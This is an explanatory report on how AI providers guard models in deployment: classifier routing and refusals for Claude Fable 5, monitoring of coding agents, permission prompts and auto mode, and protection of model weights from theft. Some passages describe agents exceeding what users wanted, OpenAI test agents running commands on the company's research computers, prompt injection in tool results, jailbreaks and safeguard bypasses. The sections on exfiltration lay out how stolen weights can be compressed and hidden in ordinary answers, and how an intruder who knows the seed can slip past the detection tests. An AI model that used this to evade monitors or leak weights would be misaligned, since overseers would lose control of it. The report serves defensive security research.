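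The two companies' results can't be ranked because they cover different kinds of misuse and use different measures of success. Adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps adjusting the prompt after each failure, remain an unsolved problem for both. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of these attacks.

### How Claude Fable 5 routes requests

When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, the server passed flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions.

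Claude Fable 5.1 uses a cascade of two classifiers for cybersecurity. A probe screens all traffic and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a separate language model. The two scores together determine whether the request is blocked. In Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, the classifiers fired so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost the same as Opus 4.8. The older model can still answer most legitimate questions, but an attacker gains almost nothing from Fable's greater skill.

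According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, biology and chemistry requests now go to Claude Opus 5, while requests about offensive hacking techniques still go to Opus 4.8. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a web page can trigger a switch even if the user's question was harmless.

Developers who use the API have to turn routing on. Otherwise, they receive a refusal, usually with a label for the subject that triggered it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a refusal can also arrive partway through an answer. If the developer has turned on both streaming and routing, the second model continues from the text already on the screen. For about an hour after the switch, the server sends new messages in that conversation straight to the second model.

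As a safeguard, Fable 5 originally gave deliberately weaker answers to requests about building advanced AI models, without telling the user. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the methods, which included changing the prompt, steering vectors and a light form of fine-tuning. A steering vector is a set of numbers that the server adds to the model's activations to change its behaviour. The server can change a prompt before it reaches the model, but the other two methods require access to the model's internals.

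Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company apologised the day after the launch and promised to make the safeguard visible. Anthropic now openly switches these requests to another model, as it does with the others. The episode shows how much control a provider has over a model on its own servers, since the product gave users no notice and they learned of the practice from a paragraph in a 319-page document.

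**Changing a filter after release.** In the same week, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government imposed export controls on June 12. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

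Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5 returned on July 1, less than three weeks after the suspension, and users did not have to install anything. Anthropic considered the original bypass minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

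**Blocking harmless requests.** Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter is likely to reach only low-risk material. Fable 5 launched with the widest such margin the company had used, which made the model much less useful in some fields. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when testers counted refusals as failures.

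A provider can narrow the margin as its classifiers improve. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced in August that a retrained classifier had cut biology-related switches by about 85%. Users could now get answers about things such as lab results and symptoms, but Fable 5 was still unsuitable for professional drug development.

### Exemptions for vetted users

A text classifier can process a request but usually has no information about who sent it. This is a particular problem in cybersecurity, where companies hire professionals to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. These professionals' requests can look identical to a criminal's. Anthropic says it is blocking this kind of work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

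Providers can solve part of the problem by applying different server-side filters to different accounts. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program blocks fewer requests from approved security professionals, and a similar programme covers the life sciences. Trained refusals are harder to adjust for each account because every customer uses the same weights.

According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, customers of those models can't use the standard application to get an exemption for uses with almost no defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware. Approval normally covers only work within the customer's own organisation. Most participants must also let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse afterwards.

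Under its 2025 plan, Anthropic can turn the classifiers back on if an exempt customer misuses the model. The weak point is the account, because a thief who steals an approved customer's access key may also get the exemption.

### Filters on the client

Users can read or disable a filter that runs in an app on their own machine, and people have done both. The Chinese edition of Skype checked messages against encrypted lists of banned words on the user's computer, and researchers had decrypted the lists by 2011. Stable Diffusion, an image generator released for download in 2022, came with a filter for sexual images that users could disable with a small change to the published code.

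If a filter runs on the client, attackers can also test as many prompts as they like against it without paying or leaving a record. On a server, each attempt goes through an account, and the provider can charge for it. Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers refuse before any output, including those about biology, to discourage large-scale attacks on its safeguards.

Software on the client can safely handle what happens after a refusal. Anthropic gives developers optional code that resends a refused request to another Claude model. A developer can change or delete this code, but Fable 5 still won't answer, because the server makes that decision. Users of Anthropic's apps can also turn off automatic switching to another model, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation.

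Client filters work well when the user wants them. The shop's website could immediately warn a customer who is about to send a credit card number to the chat assistant, while the number is still on the customer's device. A filter on the server would have to receive the number before detecting it. Apple's iPhones offer a similar option for nude pictures. The phone checks and blurs them without sending them to Apple, and an adult can turn the warning off.

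## What can the provider monitor when an agent acts on the customer's machine?

When an agent runs on a customer's laptop, the provider sees only the commands the model requests and the results the laptop sends back. The provider has to infer from these messages what the agent is doing, partly while the agent runs and partly afterwards.

### Live checks and later review

A live check, such as a classifier that screens answers, has to produce a result while the user waits and use little computing power, because it runs on so many requests. A later review works from stored logs and has more time and computing power, which is why Anthropic said in 2025 that its later reviews performed better than its live classifiers. But a later review can't take back an answer the user has read or restore a file an agent has deleted.

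Reviewing exchanges can improve the live checks, though. Reviewers can measure how often harmful exchanges get past the classifiers and how often the classifiers block harmless ones. When they find a new jailbreak, Anthropic can have a language model write many variations of it and train a classifier on them. The company aims to do this within days or weeks, and the resulting classifier works best against attacks similar to known ones.

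Some misuse shows up only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one gets through. Requests from a stolen account may also look ordinary one by one, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says such thefts are hard to detect without watching an account's traffic for abnormal behaviour. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) mentions an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

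The most detailed published figures on account-level review come from Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and 80% of these accounts involved misuse of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They catalogued 13,873 malicious actions and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100.

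One account scored 100. It belonged to a group that broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, in an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The group used only 30 kinds of attack technique. Dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. The group differed because it had built software around Claude Code that let the agent carry out successive stages of an attack without waiting for a person. A classifier that judges single requests would probably have trouble detecting this.

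The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, although Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain some of the rise. All these figures cover only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it knew in enough detail to classify, so they don't show how many it missed.

### The agent loop

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to delete a project's old test files and edit the code that refers to them. The harness sends this request to the server with a list of the available tools. The model can't access the files itself, so it returns a tool call, a structured request such as "list the contents of this folder". The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends it all back to the server. The model then uses the output to make its next tool call, perhaps to open or delete a file.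 Bolin explains that this loop ends when the model returns an ordinary message instead of a tool call.

The server can therefore intervene twice in each cycle, before it sends out a tool call and when the result comes back. Intervening on the result is useful against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page to take over the agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a probe on the server that scans tool results for such instructions. If the probe finds something suspicious, it adds a warning before the model reads the result.

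Between those two points, the harness acts alone, except when it uses tools that the provider runs. Codex's web search, for example, normally uses an index that OpenAI maintains, so OpenAI doesn't have to rely on the user's machine to report what the search returned.

### The same job on a laptop and in the provider's sandbox

On a laptop, the harness is a program under the user's control. Anthropic's *Data usage* says that the local version of Claude Code sends all prompts and model outputs over the network. When the model opens a file, the contents become a tool result, so they go to the server too. Files that no tool reads stay on the laptop. In the clean-up job, Anthropic would receive the developer's request, the folder listing, the text of the opened files and the result of the deletion. It would already have the edits and the delete command, because the model wrote them.

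None of this proves what happened on the disk, because an altered harness could report a deletion that it never carried out. Even with an unaltered harness, the provider can't tell whether the developer has a backup or what the developer does in another window. If the agent writes a program and the developer later runs it against somebody else's computer, the server may receive no record of it. Claude Code also sends Anthropic measurements such as response times, but these contain no code or file paths, and the user can turn them off.

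The provider can also run the harness. For Claude Code on the web, Anthropic copies the project into a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) on servers it manages. When the agent deletes files, it deletes them from this copy. The developer's original, stored on the code-hosting service GitHub, changes only when the agent uploads its work. Anthropic's *How we approach security* says the agent can upload only to the current working branch, one line of changes within the project. The developer's GitHub credentials stay outside the virtual machine.

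Anthropic logs every operation in these sessions, and all outgoing traffic passes through a proxy that records it and helps prevent abuse. The cloud version of Codex is similar. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it first downloads any software the project needs, then removes passwords and other secrets, and normally works offline after that.

| | Harness on the customer's laptop | Harness in the provider's sandbox |
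|---|---|---|
| What the agent deletes | The developer's own files | Files in a copy |
| What the server sees | The request, the files that the model opens, its edits and commands, and the reported results | The same, plus a log of every operation and the outgoing traffic |
| What the provider takes on trust | That the harness ran the command and reported the real output; everything else about the laptop | Who the customer is, whether they have a right to the code, and what they do with the finished work |
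| What the provider can stop | The model's next answer and the account's future access | The same, plus network connections, uploads to other branches and the virtual machine itself |

Timing matters most for the delete command. With a local harness, the server can withhold the command but cannot recall it once the laptop receives it. If the command runs in the provider's own sandbox, the provider can still block its effects on the outside world, and the developer loses only a copy if the deletion was a mistake.

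In a third arrangement, the agent's loop runs on the provider's servers and its tools run on the customer's own infrastructure. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced this option in May 2026. Because Anthropic manages the conversation, the customer presumably can't rewrite its earlier parts, as they could with an altered local harness. But the tool results still come from the customer's machines, and Anthropic has to trust that they are accurate.

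An agent controlled from a web page doesn't always run in a sandbox. Claude Code's Remote Control feature lets a user steer the agent from a browser while the program runs on the user's own computer. The provider can see the same things as in any other local session.

### Permission prompts and local sandboxes

Local coding agents have their own safeguards. Codex relies on the laptop's operating system to enforce a sandbox, which by default lets commands write only inside the project folder and blocks their network access. The agent has to ask the user before it can exceed these limits.

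This wouldn't prevent a bad deletion in the clean-up job, because in its standard mode Codex can edit files and run commands inside the project folder without asking. However, Codex keeps the folder's version history read-only, so the developer could recover any file saved there. Claude Code has an optional mode that also approves deletions inside the working folder automatically. Bolin points out that tools from add-on programs called MCP servers run outside the Codex sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

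A permission prompt works only if the user reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the requested actions are probably harmless, but users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests they read plans more carefully than prompts.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through, the test software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers might be more careful with their own files. But the decline fits Anthropic's explanation that people begin to approve out of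 habit.

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to approve an action it would otherwise block, or tool results, because an attacker might have planted instructions in them. In the clean-up job, edits inside the project would skip the classifier, while a shell command to delete files would normally go through it.

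In an earlier test, Anthropic ran the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Requests like "clean up" cause this error because they don't say which files to remove. The classifier also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. Anthropic warns that auto mode may be less safe for people who already read every prompt carefully.

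Anthropic also compared the two methods in its logs of real use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because people may choose different modes for different kinds of work.

All these safeguards protect the user from the agent, but they do little to protect other people from the user, who can approve a harmful command or turn the safeguards off. In Codex, one option removes both the sandbox and the prompts, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts disabled. Auto mode's design covers agents that are overeager, mistaken, hijacked or pursuing their own goals, but it doesn't cover malicious users, and its classifier relies on the user's messages to decide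 what the agent may do.

The espionage group in the study by Guru and colleagues ran Claude Code on its own Linux machine, with hacking tools attached as MCP servers. The attackers themselves would have answered any permission prompt on that machine, so protecting their targets depended on the server's checks and the later review of the account.

Claude Code has one local check that could protect people other than the user, but the user can switch it off with one setting. Before the agent's web tool opens a page, the harness sends the site's name to Anthropic, which compares it with a list of unsafe sites.

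An employer can monitor an agent more closely than the provider can, because it can control the laptop. OpenAI (2026) describes how it manages Codex for its own staff, with settings that employees cannot override and logs of their prompts, approvals and tool results. When security software on a computer raises an alarm, an AI system reads the Codex logs to work out what the employee had asked for, and sends its analysis to the security team. Codex doesn't export these logs by default, so a company has to set up the export itself. These controls protect the company from its employees and their agents, but they don't help if the company itself is the attacker.

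### Access through clouds, resellers and proxies

In the cases so far, the harness connects directly to the provider. If the customer buys access through another company, the provider may see less of the traffic or may not know who sent it.

When customers use a model through a third-party cloud, what the provider can monitor depends on where the model runs. Requests to Claude through Microsoft's Foundry service go to Anthropic's own infrastructure, while Google Cloud and Amazon's Bedrock keep the stored prompts and answers themselves. Claude Code also stops sending Anthropic most of its measurements and error reports by default when a customer connects through any of these clouds.

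Anthropic tries to apply the same safeguards on every platform. Its 2025 plan covered the classifiers, access rules and later review, with some technical differences in the review between platforms. In June 2026 it added a rule that every platform must keep prompts and answers for its strongest models for 30 days.

The rules differ between providers on the same cloud, though. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, which is much less customer data than it stores under the rule for Anthropic's strongest models. But if an attacker splits a task into harmless-looking requests and the classifier flags none of them, AWS has nothing to review later.

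In November 2026, Anthropic released a test version of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the logs in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with keys the customer holds. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the cloud service uses Anthropic's software to run occasional 15-minute scans of the logs for signs of a sophisticated attack. If a scan finds any, both the customer and Anthropic receive an alert, but Anthropic can't read the conversations. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company operates the safeguards, and Help Net Security reports that support for Foundry is still to come.

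OpenAI's automated review for customers with zero data retention would send the company only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

Anthropic's arrangement should work well when someone has stolen a bank's access key or an agent has done something it shouldn't, because the bank wants to know and can read its own logs. It is less reassuring if the customer is misusing the model, because Anthropic would know that something had triggered an alert, but the suspected customer would hold the evidence.

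A reseller can pass many people's requests through one account, so the provider may not be able to tell one person's pattern from another's. If the provider closes the account, it cuts off the reseller's innocent customers too. One person can also spread requests over several accounts so that each account looks ordinary.

The NSA, CISA and FBI describe both methods in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They say the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. The companies also used resellers that automatically obscure user details, and grey-market proxies called "transfer stations" to get round regional restrictions. When a provider blocked one route, their software switched to another. The advisory is about distillation, but the same routes could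 hide other misuse.

The agencies suggest looking for suspicious patterns that are visible even when the provider can't tell who the user is, such as a new account that immediately uses its full allowance or a personal subscription that handles as much traffic as a large company. They also recommend that model providers, cloud companies and resellers compare their records, because a campaign spread across all of them may look small to each one. This would require the resellers' cooperation, and some resellers attract customers because they hide users' identities.

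## How are the weights guarded while they serve the public?

Refusals and monitoring work only while the provider controls every copy of the weights. An owner can fairly easily keep a file secret if nobody needs it, by encrypting it and disconnecting the disk. But a public model's weights normally sit decrypted in the memory of many machines that exchange text with strangers all day. A thief can attack those machines directly or through something that can reach them, such as an engineer's laptop or a backup.

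### RAND's five security levels

The best-known scale for this kind of security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND. Each of its five levels corresponds to the attackers that a system could probably stop. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the levels roughly as follows.

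| Level | Attackers that the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by the leading hacking institutions, such as state agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and national security officials. The team identified 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get at the weights, and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. It included a vector if it found a real attack of that kind on some digital system, or if enough experts vouched for it. The estimates are rough averages of opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors.

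RAND concentrated on the weights because a thief who has them can skip the most expensive part of making a model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while RAND put the cost of running a stolen model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The weights are also easier to protect than the ideas behind a model, which an engineer can memorize. Weights can fill terabytes, and most people who work with a model need only its answers, so a provider can give them an interface that resists copying. RAND has since extended its levels to the ideas behind a model and lists 44 attack vectors for them.

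### Access controls at Anthropic

In its 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic considered six kinds of attack. Thieves might get in through employees' devices, suppliers' software, the company's offices or its cloud servers. They might also expand a limited account's access, and they eventually have to copy the weights out.

Under Anthropic's two-party control, an employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account still needs another person's approval, and asking for it may expose the thief.

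Anthropic also uses software allowlists, which block less sophisticated malware by letting employees' computers run only approved programs. Some changes to important code need additional reviews, and programmers must sign their changes cryptographically so nobody can submit one under another person's name. Decoy systems help the company notice intruders. In all, Anthropic added more than 100 controls, and 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related work.

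This standard seems close to Level 3 on RAND's scale, except that it does not cover insiders with access to the systems that process the weights. It also does not cover the states that target the company or about ten other groups with state-level resources. Anthropic expected tests to confirm that the model would not make these outside groups much more dangerous. That is a reasonable argument about misuse, but a state might also want the weights for their commercial or strategic value.

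Critics object that the standard excludes insiders, an exclusion Anthropic added only eight days before announcing that it was applying the standard. Criminals often break in by hacking an employee's account and using that person's access. The critics say a company can hardly promise to stop criminal gangs if it doesn't plan for the misuse of its most powerful accounts. Two-party control partly answers this objection, since one hacked account should not be enough to steal the weights.

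The critics also ask who counts as an insider. Anthropic's standard covers corporate espionage teams, yet Claude also runs in data centres owned by Amazon and Google, which compete with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it applies the same protections in every cloud, and that the standard doesn't cover theft by a cloud partner with its executives' backing, which it considers unlikely anyway. The critics have a good point about the wording, because few readers would guess that "insiders" might include another company's staff. The hardware determines whether those staff could read the weights.

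Outside assessments are more pessimistic about stopping the strongest attackers. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that found neither AI companies nor existing data centres secure enough to stop states from stealing weights. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from a policy institute, also warns of theft and sabotage if the US government does not act. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft the US standards agency published in July 2026, examines threats to data centres and gaps in their security. None of this contradicts Anthropic, which did not claim in 2025 that it could stop a determined state.

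An AI agent can also behave like an insider. In July 2026, according to OpenAI, agents it was testing ran commands on the company's own research computers.

### Egress limits and the time a theft takes

An attacker who gets past all these controls and can read the weights on a server still has to move them out of the building. Because the weights are so large, copying all of them out under an egress limit takes a long time, which gives the provider a better chance of noticing.

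Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, give a simple formula for the time. They assume that the thief cannot carry out a disk and that the provider inspects all outgoing traffic. The thief therefore has to hide the weights in ordinary answers, which go to accounts under the thief's control. The number of days is

T = (model size × fraction left after compression) / (data per user per day × accounts × share usable for hiding data)

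If a service sent out 1 TB a day, a thief who received all of this traffic and could replace every byte with weight data would steal a 1 TB model in about 1 day. If the provider checked the answers well enough to cut the usable share of the traffic to 0.5%, the theft would take about 200 days. If the thief could also shrink the weights 16-fold first, that would fall to about 12.5 days.

The formula also shows why an egress limit is not enough for a popular service. Brown and colleagues consider a 3.6 TB model with 1.8 trillion weights and 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text. Together those users need about 3 TB a day, so a limit that allowed all the legitimate traffic would also allow a thief to send out the whole model in little more than a day. Having to receive the data through fake accounts and hide it in readable text slows the thief down.

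Brown and colleagues suppose that the thief controls 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the text. Stealing the full weights would then take 6,000 days, more than 16 years. Stealing weights compressed to one thirty-second of their size would take 188 days. If every user also received one picture a day, the times would fall to 118 days for the full weights and less than 4 days for the compressed ones. Video would be faster still. The provider can avoid much of this speedup by generating pictures and video on other machines.

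The team also assumes a 0.1% chance each day that the provider notices. The chance of finishing undetected is then 0.999 raised to the number of days the theft takes, which is about 0.25% for the 6,000-day theft and 83% for the 188-day one. These figures are only illustrations, because the daily chance is a guess and the formula keeps it the same however much data the thief moves.

Anthropic called its egress limits "preliminary" in 2025 and gave no figure for them. It hoped eventually to make them so low that it would detect a theft before the attacker had finished, even if the attacker had already broken into much of its system. It also found that setting the limits forced it to work out where its data was going, which helped it spot suspicious traffic.

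### How far the weights can shrink

Providers compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed version to work immediately. A thief can compress the weights further and repair the damage later with some extra training. Brown and colleagues tested how much further the compression can go.

Their 16-fold result comes from Qwen2-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion weights. They cut each weight from 16 bits to an average of 1.15, then trained the model on 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. A model with random weights and the same extra training scored 25.6%, about what guessing would give, so the knowledge must have survived the compression. Going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to a 14-fold reduction, which would lengthen the 12.5 days above to about 14.

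Results were worse for a 7-billion-weight model. Compressing it 7-fold, to about 2.3 bits per weight, lowered its MMLU score from 70.5% to 61.2%. The team used only a twentieth as much repair training for this model, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models are harder to compress. The team suspects they are easier. It compressed the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 to 0.1 bits per weight with little numerical error, but didn't fully test whether the compressed model still worked.

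Nobody has shown that a thief could shrink a leading model 16-fold. Providers also often serve models already compressed to half or a quarter of their original size, which leaves less room for further compression. A cautious provider should still set its limits as if heavy compression will work, because the extra training costs little compared with making the model.

Brown and colleagues tried three defences that change the weights. One trains the model to resist compression, but it made the model only 3 to 10% harder to compress. Another keeps rearranging the weights, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. A thief can largely undo the rearrangement for a single layer, but rebuilding a whole model proved much harder.

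The third defence is a hidden watermark that records when and where a copy was in use. Adding it to a layer takes about a tenth of a second, and the team could still read it after further training. It could help a provider trace a stolen model back to a particular data centre, though it doesn't prevent theft. The team did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it.

### Checking answers by running them again

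A provider can probably cut the usable share more than any other part of the formula. Rinberg and colleagues propose to do this by checking that the answers leaving the server are the ones the model would have produced.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server picks one at random. A starting number, called the seed, determines all of these random choices, so the server should pick the same tokens every time it runs the same model with the same prompt and seed. If an intruder changes some of the tokens to carry hidden data, a second run will not match the first.

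In the proposed system, the provider logs each prompt, answer and seed. A separate, well-protected server takes a random sample of the logs and compares each token with the one the seed should have produced. To do this, it runs the prompt and the finished answer through the model in one pass, which is at least three times faster than normal generation.

The sample can be small. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. However, a single odd answer may not prove anything, and a sample needs about 12,500 answers to have the same chance of including at least 100.

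But honest runs don't match perfectly either. Computers round off numbers, and the order in which a chip adds them can slightly change the total. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one is chosen. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times and found that the answers branched at about 5% of points. On their own machine, with Llama-3.1-8B, only 0.2% of points branched.

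An intruder can hide data in these near-ties because either token looks legitimate. The checking server estimates how likely it is that rounding caused each mismatch and accepts the token if that explanation is plausible. Otherwise, it labels the token "suspicious" if it was among the model's top few guesses and "dangerous" if it was not. A choice among eight tokens can carry at most 3 bits, while a free choice from the whole vocabulary can carry about 16. Adding up these maximums gives an upper limit on how much data any intruder could send, whatever encoding they use.

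They tested the method on answers to 500 real chat prompts. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a downloadable model with 30 billion weights, the limit was below 0.5% of the information that unchecked text could carry. The 200-day figure above comes from this result.

The false-positive rate is less clear. The abstract gives it as below 10⁻², or 1%, but the list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%, and the results don't show which is right. The rate is per token, so for 500-token answers, 1% would mean an average of five false flags per answer, while 0.01% would mean one in every twenty answers.

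The guarantee also holds only if the log is complete, the intruder doesn't know which answers the provider will check, and the checking server is secure. A real intruder would try to break these conditions. The method covers only the text of answers, so it would miss data that an intruder sent through the timing of those answers. Many providers speed up generation by having a small model draft the text, and the check would need changes to handle this.

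### A running test, and the leaks it misses

Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine weak evidence from many answers. A provider that reacts to every dangerous token will soon raise a false alarm, but if it waits for stronger evidence in a single answer, a patient thief can stay below the threshold indefinitely.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, published a solution in October. Their test works like a gambler who bets that the server is compromised. The gambler starts with a stake of 1. After each answer, the test looks for a mismatch between tokens that were not nearly tied, and multiplies the stake by

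1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is an upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ is the size of the bet, which the test calculates from earlier answers.

If q is 0.1 and λ is 2, an answer with a mismatch multiplies the stake by 2.8, and an answer without one multiplies it by 0.8. If one honest answer in ten has a mismatch, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the gambler makes no money on average. On a compromised server, mismatches are more frequent, so the stake grows. The real test runs seven of these bets at once, each with a different definition of "nearly tied", and averages the stakes.

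The alarm sounds when the average reaches 200. A fair or losing game has at most a 0.5% chance of ever multiplying a stake by 200. The team allows another 0.5% for a bad estimate of q, so the chance of any false alarm stays below 1% even if the provider checks after every answer for years.

They tried the method on four models, with 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each setting. Some of the simulated intruders knew the seed and others did not.

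| Model | Intruder without the seed: median answers before the alarm | Intruder with the seed, slowest leak: streams caught | Intruder with the seed, fastest leak: streams caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 5.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% | 0% |

The test caught every intruder without the seed and never raised a false alarm. For comparison, the team also applied the earlier method, set to raise an alarm at the first dangerous token. It missed all of these intruders and raised false alarms on almost every honest stream. This comparison does little to show which false-positive rate is right, because even at 0.01%, an alarm this sensitive would go off in nearly every stream of 250 answers.

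An intruder who knows the seed can see where the near-ties are and change tokens only there. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the test missed even the fastest leak of this kind, about one hidden bit in every 33 tokens. This model's unaltered answers already contain many mismatches, including some that are not at near-ties, so the intruder's changes don't stand out.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues think that keeping leaks this slow may hinder the theft of a whole model but would not protect small secrets, such as a password. The formula supports the first claim only if compression fails. At four bytes of text per token, one bit in 33 tokens is about 0.1% of the traffic. Our thief, stealing a 1 TB model from a service that sends 1 TB a day, would then need almost three years, or about 66 days with 16-fold compression. Both times assume that the thief receives every answer the service sends, which would be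 very hard to arrange.

A provider could do better than the experiment in some ways. The team estimated q from only 125 answers per model, so it had to be cautious, while a real service could use millions. Keeping the seed on a separate machine would leave the stronger intruder with only the weaker one's capabilities. The simulated intruders also relied on an accomplice who could see the probabilities of the leading tokens, which Anthropic's interface doesn't provide.

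In other ways a real service would be harder to check. A busy server processes many requests together, which is the most common cause of rounding differences, but the experiment handled one at a time. The provider also has to calibrate the test when it knows the server has not been compromised, and recalibrate if the software or the users' questions change much.

### A data centre built for the purpose

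All these measures add protection to an ordinary data centre. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) instead describes a facility whose building, hardware and software have only the functions needed to run a model. The design aims for Level 5.

Two of the three main protections for the weights are partitioning and the data diode. Partitioning divides the system into separate zones, so that an attacker who breaks into one does not get the rest. A data diode is a connection whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. For example, the sending end might have a light and no sensor, and the receiving end a sensor and no light, so no software fault can reverse the flow.

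A diode can stop data from leaving through the path that brings prompts in, which presumably leaves the provider with far fewer exits to limit and check. It can't close the outgoing path completely, because answers still have to reach users.

The third part is the set of rules for messages between zones. RAND wants formal verification of these rules, meaning a mathematical proof that the system follows its specification for every possible input. Ordinary testing covers only the inputs someone thought to try, and an attacker will look for the others.

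In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a set of slides from March 2026, Comer (of RAND) and Young describe how a project to protect an AI data centre against states arrived at a similar design. The team listed every step the data centre had to perform, removed all the features it could do without, and defined how the remaining parts should behave. The result had fixed software, no networking, few people on site and a service that tolerates delays and interruptions. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside".

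A public chatbot could hardly run under those terms. When RAND set out its levels in 2024, it assumed that commercial models must always be available online and that this limits how far a provider can isolate them. Fixed software would also prevent the provider from quickly repairing safeguards that have to run beside the model, such as activation probes. The provider could still update a text classifier if it ran outside the sealed data centre.

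RAND therefore recommends its design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It says builders could start now with proven technology, but that claim still needs testing, and the next step is detailed design and prototypes. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first version from May 2026, aims for the same level of security at companies that develop leading models. It calls for standards that fit each use, can change over time and let people get their work done.

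### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A provider can show that it complies by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text the EU published in July 2025.

Under the Code, the provider must state which attackers it intends to stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. It must then adopt the measures the Code lists or others that achieve the same aims. For the weights, the list includes encryption, multi-factor login and a register of every device and location that holds a copy. The list also mentions limits on output rates as one way to make theft harder. The Code exempts a model if anyone can already download the weights of a more capable one.

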